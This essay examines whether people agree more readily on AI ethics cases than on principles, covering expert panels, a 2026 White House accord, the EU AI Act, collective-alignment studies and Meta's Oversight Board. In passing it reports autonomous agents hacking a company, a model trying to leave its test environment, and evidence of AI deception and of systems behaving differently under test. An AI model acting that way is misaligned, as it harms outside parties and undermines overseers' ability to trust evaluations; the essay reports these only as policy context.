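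Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, worked on its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, they included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He recalled that the chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and that industry members then wanted the phrase "red lines" removed too. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) wrote that "there are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The final guidelines list weapons and citizen scoring among their examples of "critical concerns".

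Metzinger argued for red lines on the grounds that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable. If he was right, a committee that always balances principles will get those situations wrong. He was ambivalent about the final guidelines. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with several members of the group, he called them the best document on the subject anywhere. In an article excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had helped him with drafts that the group did not use, was also disappointed.

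Both men had lost the argument, and their opponents may have had better reasons than they allowed. A member could sincerely think that an ethics guideline was the wrong place to ban a weapon, since only legislators can do that. The group was also able to agree on a ban: its second report, published in June 2019, advised governments to prohibit the mass scoring of individuals. The European Commission left that advice out of its 2020 White Paper on AI. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group protested that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

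### A council that never met

Google's outside AI ethics council ended before its members could deliberate. On March 26, 2019, the company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member turned down his seat. On April 4, Google dissolved the council, which had planned four meetings that year.

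Like Google's council, the American bioethics committee that expired in 1989 broke down over who should belong, and the designers of both had wanted a range of political views. But opponents needed a deadlock in Congress to stop that committee, whereas Google could end its council as soon as it became embarrassing. Members of a company's council have little reason to spend a year on one hard rule, as the National Commission did, if the company may not keep them that long.

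### From forty-two countries to six companies

Governments have found it just as easy to agree on principles. In May 2019, forty-two countries adopted AI principles drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation with ten principles in November 2021. The recommendation also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but this falls short of agreement on a case because it isn't binding, some of the states that adopted it watch their own citizens closely, and nobody has the job of deciding what counts as mass surveillance.

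On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI." The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

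IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the terms, which commit each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator both assess the monitoring, and a committee of the company's board reviews the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

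On December 3, officials met the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord is more specific than a list of principles. Like the National Commission's rule on fetal research before a planned abortion, it specifies who should examine a problem, not what the answer should be. But the commissioners wanted one national body to decide their problem cases in public, whereas each of these companies chooses its own auditor and board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not adopt a common testing method. The published terms also do not identify a test result that would require a company to hold back a model, so six companies with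 the same result could make different decisions.

One commitment does concern a specific kind of case. The companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking other people's systems. A few months earlier, OpenAI's autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own. Everyone in the room could condemn hacking a stranger's computers, much as the commissioners could all condemn Tuskegee.

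### Whether to slow down

The signatories had already disagreed about a more expensive decision, whether to slow the development of the most advanced models. Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to do so. His plan would have the leading companies give outside evaluators the same daily access as employees, governments help coordinate the companies, and democratic countries try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk backed him within a day or so (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists the head of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

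Huang said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", and Zuckerberg thought that competition would push companies to make their models safe without an industry-wide slowdown, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Leaders at four of the six companies therefore supported slowing down, and leaders at two opposed it. All six companies were still able to sign the accord two weeks later because nothing in it required anyone to slow down.

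The supporters also meant different things by slowing down. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also proposed five principles for a federal law, including mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, with a regulator able to block a dangerous model. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed a flexible limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence.

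In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that even Anthropic's standards are adequate. He argues that by racing to build the strongest models, the company encourages others to race too. Anyone who shares that view will see a six-week delay as a minor change to a policy that is mistaken as a whole.

A slogan settles little even when all the AI companies accept it. In November, leaders at Meta and OpenAI warned against handing control of society to AI, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will to it. None of them disputed the principle. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Amodei complains that some chief executives repeat that AI should be "just a tool" without doing anything different in their own products. He accepted that limits might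 be necessary on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, but did not say where to draw the line. By then Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code.

### Why most bodies stopped at principles

Mittelstadt thought the similarity between AI ethics and medical ethics was misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a legal duty to put their patients first, while the managers of a private company answer mainly to its shareholders. Doctors also have a long history of codes and scandals to learn from, including Tuskegee and the Belmont Report. They have ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents. And a doctor can lose her license, while a programmer expelled from a professional association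 can keep programming.

His fourth contrast has the best evidence. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional society, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites an analysis of many studies, which found that a code makes no discernible difference to unethical behavior unless an organization builds it into its culture and enforces it.

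The first three contrasts make medicine sound more orderly than it is. Ethics consultants agreed on only one of Fox and Stocking's seven cases, and IRBs have reached different decisions on identical proposals. A common profession can't explain why the National Commission agreed either, since its members included lawyers, ethicists and a social worker as well as doctors. But Congress had told the commissioners to make recommendations about particular kinds of research, and the Secretary had to respond to them. Most AI bodies had no such instructions and no official who had to respond. If the members of an AI ethics group cannot agree about facial recognition, they can leave it out and still publish their principles, whereas a commission that Congress has asked about research on prisoners has to address it.

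Another reason, according to Mittelstadt, is that AI is useful in almost every kind of work. A group that tries to cover criminal sentencing, insurance and medicine in one document has to write in general terms. The European group's 52 members tried to cover all of these at once, whereas the National Commission spent its first months only on fetal research.

Critics most often cite commercial interest as the explanation. According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger told university leaders that companies had created an industry of "ethics washing", cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation. Companies lose nothing by promising fairness, but those that sell facial recognition would lose revenue if it were banned. Huang's position is similarly easy to understand, since a slower AI industry would presumably buy fewer chips from Nvidia.

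But companies wrote fewer than a quarter of the documents in the 2019 survey, and government agencies, which had no products to sell, were vague too. The desire to avoid regulation also does not explain why Amodei asked for a law and OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements. They may have done so because leading companies gain when rules burden their rivals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested something similar in December when he said that powerful figures with vested interests should not set the pace of AI. But an argument that can explain both a company's resistance to regulation and its support for regulation does not explain much about either.

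### What a vague agreement is good for

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) distinguishes two uses for principles. One is as a starting point for more detailed rules, and Seger accepts that this runs into the difficulty Mittelstadt described. The other is to influence the culture of a profession. People who have learned to talk about fairness and accountability may be more willing to follow later rules on those subjects. Seger therefore wants principles to supplement outside regulation rather than replace it.

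Research on codes partly supports her view, since it found that codes work when an organization has both the culture and the enforcement to back them. The Belmont Report is a less encouraging precedent. Twenty years after it appeared, Jonsen met many IRB members who knew the federal regulations but had never heard of the report's principles.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) address a disagreement among people who work on AI policy. Some worry mainly about present harms, such as biased software, and others about the dangers of much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas propose that the two groups seek what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they support the same policy without settling their deeper disagreement. They describe this as a stopgap for urgent problems where agreement about theory is a long way off. They warn that new questions could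 suddenly break such an agreement, and that a carelessly worded one may just add more principles to the many that already exist.

People who disagree about whether to slow AI development can still support similar measures. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a December 2026 forum in Hong Kong where Gong opposed the American calls for a slowdown and said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. But he also urged mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and Amodei's proposed law would require companies to report serious incidents publicly. Gao Wen, who directs a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount", yet he would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on systems that build their own successors. Gao's and Amodei's proposals differ, but they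 are much closer than the two men's views on the pace of AI in general.

Turning this into a policy would take more work. Gong pointed out that the United States and China would first have to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents to report. A model hacking a company would presumably qualify, but a model trying and failing to leave its test environment might not.

Mittelstadt also wanted more attention to particular cases, and proposed that researchers study AI systems inside the companies that build them. The results would be used to specify principles and define precedents, much as a casuist builds a stock of settled cases. He also wanted governments to license the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police.

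### Practices that governments have banned

The strongest evidence against the idea that people can agree only on principles for AI is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. As adopted, it bans eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
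- exploiting the weaknesses of children, disabled people or the poor to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in school
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
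- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

Several of these have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

The list includes social scoring, one of the two red lines that Metzinger described. It leaves out the other, autonomous weapons, because the Act does not cover military uses of AI.

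The bans on emotion recognition resemble the National Commission's approach to psychosurgery. Legislators left emotion recognition legal in most places but banned it in offices and schools, where the people being observed can't easily leave. The commissioners had added safeguards for people under someone else's authority, such as prisoners.

Lawmakers reached Article 5 by bargaining and majority vote, so it is evidence of compromise more than of consensus. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted the police to be able to use it, and the two sides settled on a ban with exceptions, much as Warnock's committee settled on fourteen days. But unlike people drafting a guideline, they could not leave the subject out.

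## What happens when people are asked to settle AI cases?

European legislators had to decide about facial recognition because they were writing a law. Since 2023, researchers have tried to create similar pressure to decide by asking lawyers, students and ordinary users what an AI system should do in a particular situation. If Toulmin was right about the National Commission, people with rival values should agree more easily on the answers than on the principles behind them.

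*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) traces the expectation that people will converge on cases to the common law and, most directly, to Sunstein's defense of reasoning by analogy. Only a few studies provide evidence on whether people do converge.

### Precedents for a chatbot

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, set out to build a stock of precedents for AI systems, with a grant from OpenAI. They began with 33 legal questions that someone might put to a chatbot, many of them from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and wants a legal strategy. In August 2023, the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including practicing lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts discussed which of five kinds of response would be appropriate:

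- a warning that the question breaks the rules
- a refusal with advice to see a professional
- a general answer
- a detailed answer citing specific laws
- a follow-up question

Before choosing a response for the game company, the experts wanted to know where it operated, what data it collected and whether any of its players were children. Casuists call such details circumstances, and the researchers used them much as a casuist would. They had a language model rewrite each question with one circumstance changed, such as whether the company's advertisers also collected data.

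Feng and colleagues reported no figures on how often the lawyers in their workshops chose the same response. They planned to have members of the public rate the responses next. They also warned that cases on which people take no firm position may make weak precedents. Leaving those cases out makes sense when building a stock of precedents, but the resulting collection would make people look more united than they are.

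### Americans vote on general rules

If people readily agreed on principles for AI, there would be less need for cases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) tested whether they do with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. All of them had at least read or talked about generative AI. On a website, they proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant proposals, 275 remained.

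The votes were mostly lopsided. The researchers measured division on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when the vote splits evenly. The median rule scored 0.25, the equivalent of a seven-to-one vote. They also sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns and kept the rules that did well in both. They multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement and set the cutoff at about 0.72, so a rule with 90 percent support in each group passed with a score of 0.81.

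People who disagree about a great deal can therefore agree on general rules for a chatbot, much as the organizations in Jobin's survey agreed on fairness and privacy. But voters judged each rule separately. The finished list favored objective answers and friendly ones, and a chatbot may be unable to be both when a man asks whether his hopeless business plan will work. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had left such trade-offs to the model. Critics of the method point to winning statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which nobody has a reason to oppose.

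### Advice about an abortion

Those critics, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, for *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They chose three questions they expected to be divisive. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on January 6, 2021.

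Each participant picked a question, and a chatbot interviewed them about what an AI system should consider when answering it. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot might ask what good the rule protected, or ask about a choice they had made. It then summarized their answers on a card. According to one card, the AI system should consider whether it could encourage the girl to choose for herself without imposing an agenda. According to another, it should consider whether it could help her find someone with more life experience. The researchers report that 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

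The participants then compared cards. Each read three stories, written by a language model, in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser in that situation. This produced a network of 85 values and 100 comparisons. When shown where their own value was placed in the network, 89 percent of participants thought its position was fair.

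This is a surprising amount of agreement about abortion, but the participants never had to agree on what to tell the girl. Their cards are closer to Jonsen's maxims than to verdicts. A Catholic and a secular liberal could both want her to talk to someone wiser but disagree about whether that person should be a priest or a doctor. Like the National Commission, the participants also didn't have to decide whether abortion is wrong.

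The method also made agreement more likely. The language model wrote its stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues conceded that a convincing story might sway people. They also left out the roughly 4 percent of conflicts that they could not resolve.

The study did better than the national commissions at including people with direct experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These participants most often expressed a value the researchers named "Informed Autonomy", which rose to the top of the ranking even though the other participants did not know who had proposed it. The National Commission had no comparable way to give weight to what prisoners knew.

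### Students write their own rules

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the only one of these studies with a proper comparison group. In *PolicyCraft*, they asked 68 students in two university classes to write the rules for using generative AI in their own courses. The instructors, who were among the researchers, would base the official policy on those rules.

The researchers randomly assigned half of each class to a website where students could propose, edit and discuss rules. The other half could also describe specific cases and vote on whether each should be allowed, whatever the current rule said. The site showed a warning when a rule conflicted with the majority's vote on a case. For example, one draft let students use AI to brainstorm for a project if the ideas ultimately came from the students. Someone added a case that this rule seemed to forbid but most voters wanted to allow. The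 site flagged the conflict, another student rewrote the rule, and after further changes it won a majority. Beauchamp and Childress had recommended a similar back-and-forth between principles and judgments about cases.

After three days, the students voted on their group's rules. In the table, a rule counts as well supported if votes for it exceeded votes against it by more than half the size of the group.

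| | Class 1, rules only | Class 1, rules and cases | Class 2, rules only | Class 2, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Well-supported rules | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share well supported | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |
| Average division (0 = unanimous, 1 = even split) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Students who worked with cases also found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed with them, perhaps because everyone was looking at the same cases. Students without the case tools still thought of cases, and said a specific case had prompted 53 percent of their edits and new rules, compared with 58 percent in the case groups. But students in the case groups responded more often to a case that somebody else had raised, 32 percent of the time compared with 19 percent.

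The advantage is smaller than it looks from the percentages, at least in the second class, where the two groups produced seven and eight well-supported rules. The main difference there was that the group without cases proposed more rules that failed. The students had all chosen courses on how people interact with technology, and nobody checked whether they held rival moral views. They were also deciding about homework, on which a Kantian and a utilitarian might not differ much.

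Students from outside the classes rated the finished rules without knowing which groups had written them, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Some outsiders thought the rules written from cases were clearer about what students could do, and others thought them too detailed to remember. Arguing over cases seems to have helped participants agree with one another, but it did not make their rules noticeably more acceptable to outsiders.

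### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular answers without reading the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

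That figure is weak evidence that the participants agreed with one another. Suppose that 80 percent of them prefer the same answer on each question, and the model always gives that answer. The average participant would agree with the model 80 percent of the time, even though a fifth of participants disagreed with the majority on every question. OpenAI recognized that these disagreements mattered and left them for later research.

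Two smaller studies did measure agreement between people. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated an AI system's behavior in each of 50 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was probably easier on the 20 scenarios that an AI judge had scored as clear successes or failures, but the other 30 were borderline.

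The researchers also asked raters which criteria justified their scores and compared the answers with those of the AI judge. The people and the AI judge usually gave similar scores. Their reasons for good scores overlapped fairly well (0.69 out of 1), but their reasons for bad scores hardly overlapped at all (0.11). This looks like Toulmin's description of the commissioners, who were surer of their conclusions than of their reasons. But one of the parties here is a machine, and the researchers thought unclear criteria or the design of the rating form might explain some of the mismatch.

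In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether each of 60 answers complied with a particular statement in the Model Spec. Agreement was low on a scale that corrects for chance, apparently because nearly all the answers complied. If two raters each approve 90 percent of answers, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so even 85 percent agreement would score only 0.17. The raters agreed with AI judges at least as well as with each other. We can learn little from such a measure about how people handle hard cases when almost every case is easy.

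### Who decides the examples in company rules?

OpenAI's Model Spec already combines cases with principles. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as covering both background values and explicit rules, and the Spec illustrates many of them with sample requests and good and bad replies. The first version, from 2024, paired someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting with a shopkeeper who wants to know which methods thieves use. The model should refuse the first and help the second, even though the shopkeeper may be lying. A casuist would recognize this method, since the two requests call for much the same information and differ in their stated purpose.

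OpenAI's employees decide what the right reply is. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credited both outside feedback and OpenAI's own research for the February 2025 revision of the Model Spec. OpenAI also reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and it planned to add cases from real use to the set it uses to test its models.

After the 2025 survey, researchers and an AI model turned the participants' rankings into proposed changes. The company reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It was less willing to change its highest-ranking rules, and it did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. Its reviewers had a reason not to defer completely to participants, who looked at one conversation at a time and could not see, for example, that a permissive rule might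 allow political manipulation on a large scale.

The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains values, but it also works through examples. In one, an airline tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather. Claude should comply, as a new employee would, assuming the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. Anthropic consulted outside experts but wrote the text itself. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help write and keep revising such documents, and sketches how Denmark might begin.

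Even a detailed document leaves many cases open. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving its computing to the cloud will halve costs. The twelve models they tested, from four companies, gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests.

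They then asked three AI judges from different companies whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, or 0.42 on a scale that corrects for chance. The judges often interpreted the same principle differently. In random samples, a majority of the judges found that all five models had violated the spec on 1.1 percent of requests. This rose to 5.1 percent for the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed most, and the researchers traced many of these failures to contradictions or ambiguous wording in the spec.

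Nobody has shown that people would read it more consistently than the AI judges did, and the record of IRBs gives little reason to expect greater consistency.

### A board that publishes its minority views

Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest thing to a standing body for such cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the board and funds it through a trust. The board issued its first decisions in January 2021, and its members have included lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians from many countries. Most of its cases concern what people post, not what an AI system says, but an automated system has often made the initial decision about the post. In one early case, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian user's pictures about breast cancer because they showed nipples.

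A panel of five Board members considers a full case and tries to reach consensus. If they cannot, the majority decides and the published ruling explains the minority's view. A majority of the whole Board must approve the ruling. Meta must carry out the decision about the particular post unless that would break the law. It must also respond publicly to any broader recommendation, which it can reject. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had a similar duty to respond to the National Commission.

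The Board seems to have agreed most easily on cases in which someone was plainly wronged. In 2024 it considered two AI-generated nude images resembling female public figures, one Indian and one American. It found that both broke Meta's rules. It also wanted the relevant rule to focus on the woman's lack of consent, because the existing phrase about "derogatory" editing was unclear.

The members have disagreed about political posts. Later in 2024, a majority let Meta leave up three posts containing the Palestinian slogan "From the river to the sea". A minority thought Meta should presume that the phrase glorified Hamas unless the context clearly showed otherwise. In April 2025, a majority allowed two videos that objected to transgender people using women's bathrooms and competing in girls' sports, while a minority would have removed them. In both cases, the members still disagreed after studying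 the details of the same posts.

In its most famous case, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the Capitol riot. Its May 2021 decision objected, however, that an indefinite suspension had no basis in the company's rules. The Board sent the case back to Facebook, which had asked for its help, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. The National Commission, by contrast, had wanted a separate national body to settle its hardest questions.

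The Board's members share more principles than the commissioners did, by Toulmin's account. They apply Meta's published rules and the international law of free expression, which requires a restriction to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. When they split over a slogan, they usually agree that these are the right tests but disagree about whether the restriction meets them. Much the same was true of the National Commission's dissents on research on sick children.

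Outsiders cannot tell whether the splits follow members' moral or political outlooks, because the Board does not say who sat on a panel or how each member voted. The Board picks a few dozen cases a year from an enormous number of appeals and favors difficult ones, so its rulings probably contain more disagreement than a random sample would. Giving the same post to two panels would show how much a ruling depends on the members, but the Board does not do this.

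## Does agreement on cases scale to the open-ended behaviour of AI systems?

Meta's Oversight Board picks a few dozen cases a year and discusses each one. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has to respond to every request, and no panel could discuss more than a tiny fraction of them. Toulmin described an ancient version of this problem in the same 1982 lecture where he recounted the National Commission's agreement.

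### From the pontiffs to the empire

Toulmin drew on *Regulae Juris*, a history of legal rules by the Roman law scholar Peter Stein. For its first three hundred years, Rome had judges but no explicit concept of a legal rule. The judges were priests called pontiffs, who could decide a dispute without citing a rule or giving a reason. Rome was then a small town, and its people shared ideas about fairness and property that settled most disputes. The pontiffs mainly heard the unclear ones, and people trusted them to find the more reasonable side, much as a company and a union now trust a labour arbitrator.

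Stein gave five reasons why this did not last, one of which was the caseload. The city grew until the pontiffs could not hear every dispute, so junior judges took on some of the work. People trusted them less, and their rulings needed rules to keep them consistent. The same pressure applies to AI, since few users have any reason to trust a chatbot as Romans trusted a pontiff. But junior judges had different temperaments, while every copy of a model has had the same training, so the copies will probably be more consistent but will also make the same mistakes everywhere at once.

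Teaching was another reason, because the pontiffs' discretion rested on their personal characters, which a law school could not pass on to students as easily as rules. This matters less for AI, because developers can train a model on examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares a model's training data to a judge's precedents. But users also need to know what to expect from AI, and they cannot read a hundred thousand examples. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, asks for a few rules that everyone can understand in place of long documents written by lawyers for lawyers.

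Rome also acquired an empire. The conquered peoples had their own customary laws, and officials could reconcile these with Roman law only by matching one set of rules to another. This is probably the strongest pressure on an AI system with users in most countries, because those users do not share the ideas that settled most Roman quarrels. Governments find it easier to agree on a text. On October 6, 2026, the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*

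The empire's bureaucracy also needed rules. Toulmin illustrated the harm rules can do with a television report about a disabled young woman whose social security payments did not cover her rent and food. She started a telephone answering service from her bed, and the local office cut her benefits and told her to repay some of the money. She killed herself. Toulmin was struck that the reporter called for a rule to prevent such things, rather than for officials to have more discretion. AI companies and their regulators will also be drawn to rules, since an auditor can check whether a model followed a rule more easily than whether it showed good judgment.

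Stein's last reason was Greek philosophy, which gave lawyers such as Cicero an interest in universal reason. The long lists of AI principles are an obvious parallel, though running a chatbot doesn't require writing one.

Under Constantine, ordinary Roman judges applied general rules with very little discretion, and the emperor reserved to his own court the power to make exceptions. Toulmin thought this arrangement led people to suspect that law and justice were different things. AI companies are in a position similar to Constantine's when their own staff decide which exceptions to write into a model's rules.

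He did not want to return to judgment by the pontiffs. He thought that rules suit dealings between strangers, who have no basis for making allowances for one another, and that discretion suits families and friends. A chatbot's dealings with its users fit neither description well. It usually has little information about the person using it, but people tell it things they would otherwise tell a friend, and good advice for one of them may be bad for another.

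His history shows why Rome adopted rules, but not that reasoning from cases must fail in a large society. English and American judges have relied on precedent for centuries, in populations far larger than early Rome's. They can do so because they publish their reasons, which the pontiffs were not required to do. Past cases can therefore guide many people who do not know the judges, if someone records the reasons for each decision.

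### Which of the commission's advantages could an AI body have?

The National Commission had several advantages that may have helped its members agree or helped their agreement become law. The table compares its position with that of bodies that write norms for AI.

| Condition | National Commission | AI bodies now | Could a government supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded subject | Mainly research on human subjects | Occasionally | Yes |
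| Agreed scandals | Tuskegee and others | A few | No |
| Time | Nearly four years | Often months, while the systems change | Partly |
| Facts seen at first hand | Prison visits, commissioned studies | Mostly what companies choose to show | Yes, by requiring access |
| An official who must answer | The Secretary | Rarely | Yes, within one country |

In his 1998 talk, Jonsen doubted that any single statement could cover all of bioethics, but thought that principles could cover parts of it. Britain's medicines regulator has taken this approach to AI by setting up a commission on AI in healthcare alone, which reported in September 2026. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that hospitals must ask both whether a model is safe and whether particular people are using it safely in a particular place for a particular purpose. The second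 question is the kind that casuists ask, and a body that covered every use of AI could hardly begin to answer it.

Nearly everyone condemns AI agents that break into a stranger's computers and software that makes nude images of women without their consent. But these acts resemble burglary and sexual abuse, which people already condemned. Agreement about them does little to settle what a chatbot should tell a girl who is considering an abortion.

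The commissioners finished their first subject in less than six months, so a body can sometimes work quickly, but passing a law takes longer. The 1990 act came six years after Warnock's report. Britain could tolerate the delay because scientists were nowhere near her fourteen-day limit.

Careful rules can become outdated. Jonsen recalled that the AIDS epidemic came only a few years after the Belmont Report, and that desperate patients then claimed a right to be research subjects. The commissioners had been thinking mainly about protecting people from research. A legislature can fix this kind of gap by amending the law. The law professor Sarah Devaney told a parliamentary discussion meeting that amendments had kept the 1990 embryology act up to date with developments, according to Science in Parliament's *PSC Disc Meeting 18th May 2026*. But companies replace their AI models every few months,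 which is more often than any legislature amends its laws.

An AI commission could see the facts at first hand, as the prison visitors did, but unlike them it could also repeat a request to a system with one detail changed and see whether the answer changed. Its members would need access to the companies' systems, and *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for independent reviewers to be embedded in the companies right away. But a system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, has pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

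Any legislature could copy the Secretary's duty to respond. The Cruz-Warnock bill may not, since the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement mentions no official who would have to answer the new commission. Europe already has a standing adviser, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which can take up a subject at the European Commission's request or on its own initiative. Its latest advice, from November 2026, is *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism).

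The National Commission also benefited from the government's power over research funding, which will be hard to recreate for AI. Jonsen called its field "a fairly constrained enterprise", in which the government paid particular institutions for particular kinds of research and could take the money away. By 1998, he said, many people were doing research outside that system. Most of the money for advanced AI is private, and companies can operate across borders, so a government would have to rely on fines, licences or its own purchasing.

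### Reasons to think it could work

The commissioners did not have to judge every experiment on a child, because local boards could sort new proposals into the commission's four categories. AI systems receive an endless variety of requests, but the serious disputes about how to answer them may fall into a few kinds. In OpenAI's survey, most disagreements with its Model Spec fell under three headings, one of which was political content. A commission could discuss three subjects of that size. However, OpenAI chose the requests, so the survey may have missed other kinds of dispute.

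Precedents also become more useful as they accumulate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people discover what a rule means by applying it to many different cases and resolving the ambiguities that come up. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about courts, where real disputes make the law more complete over time. It finds that current alignment methods generally lack robust tools for resolving ambiguity in a company's written specifications.

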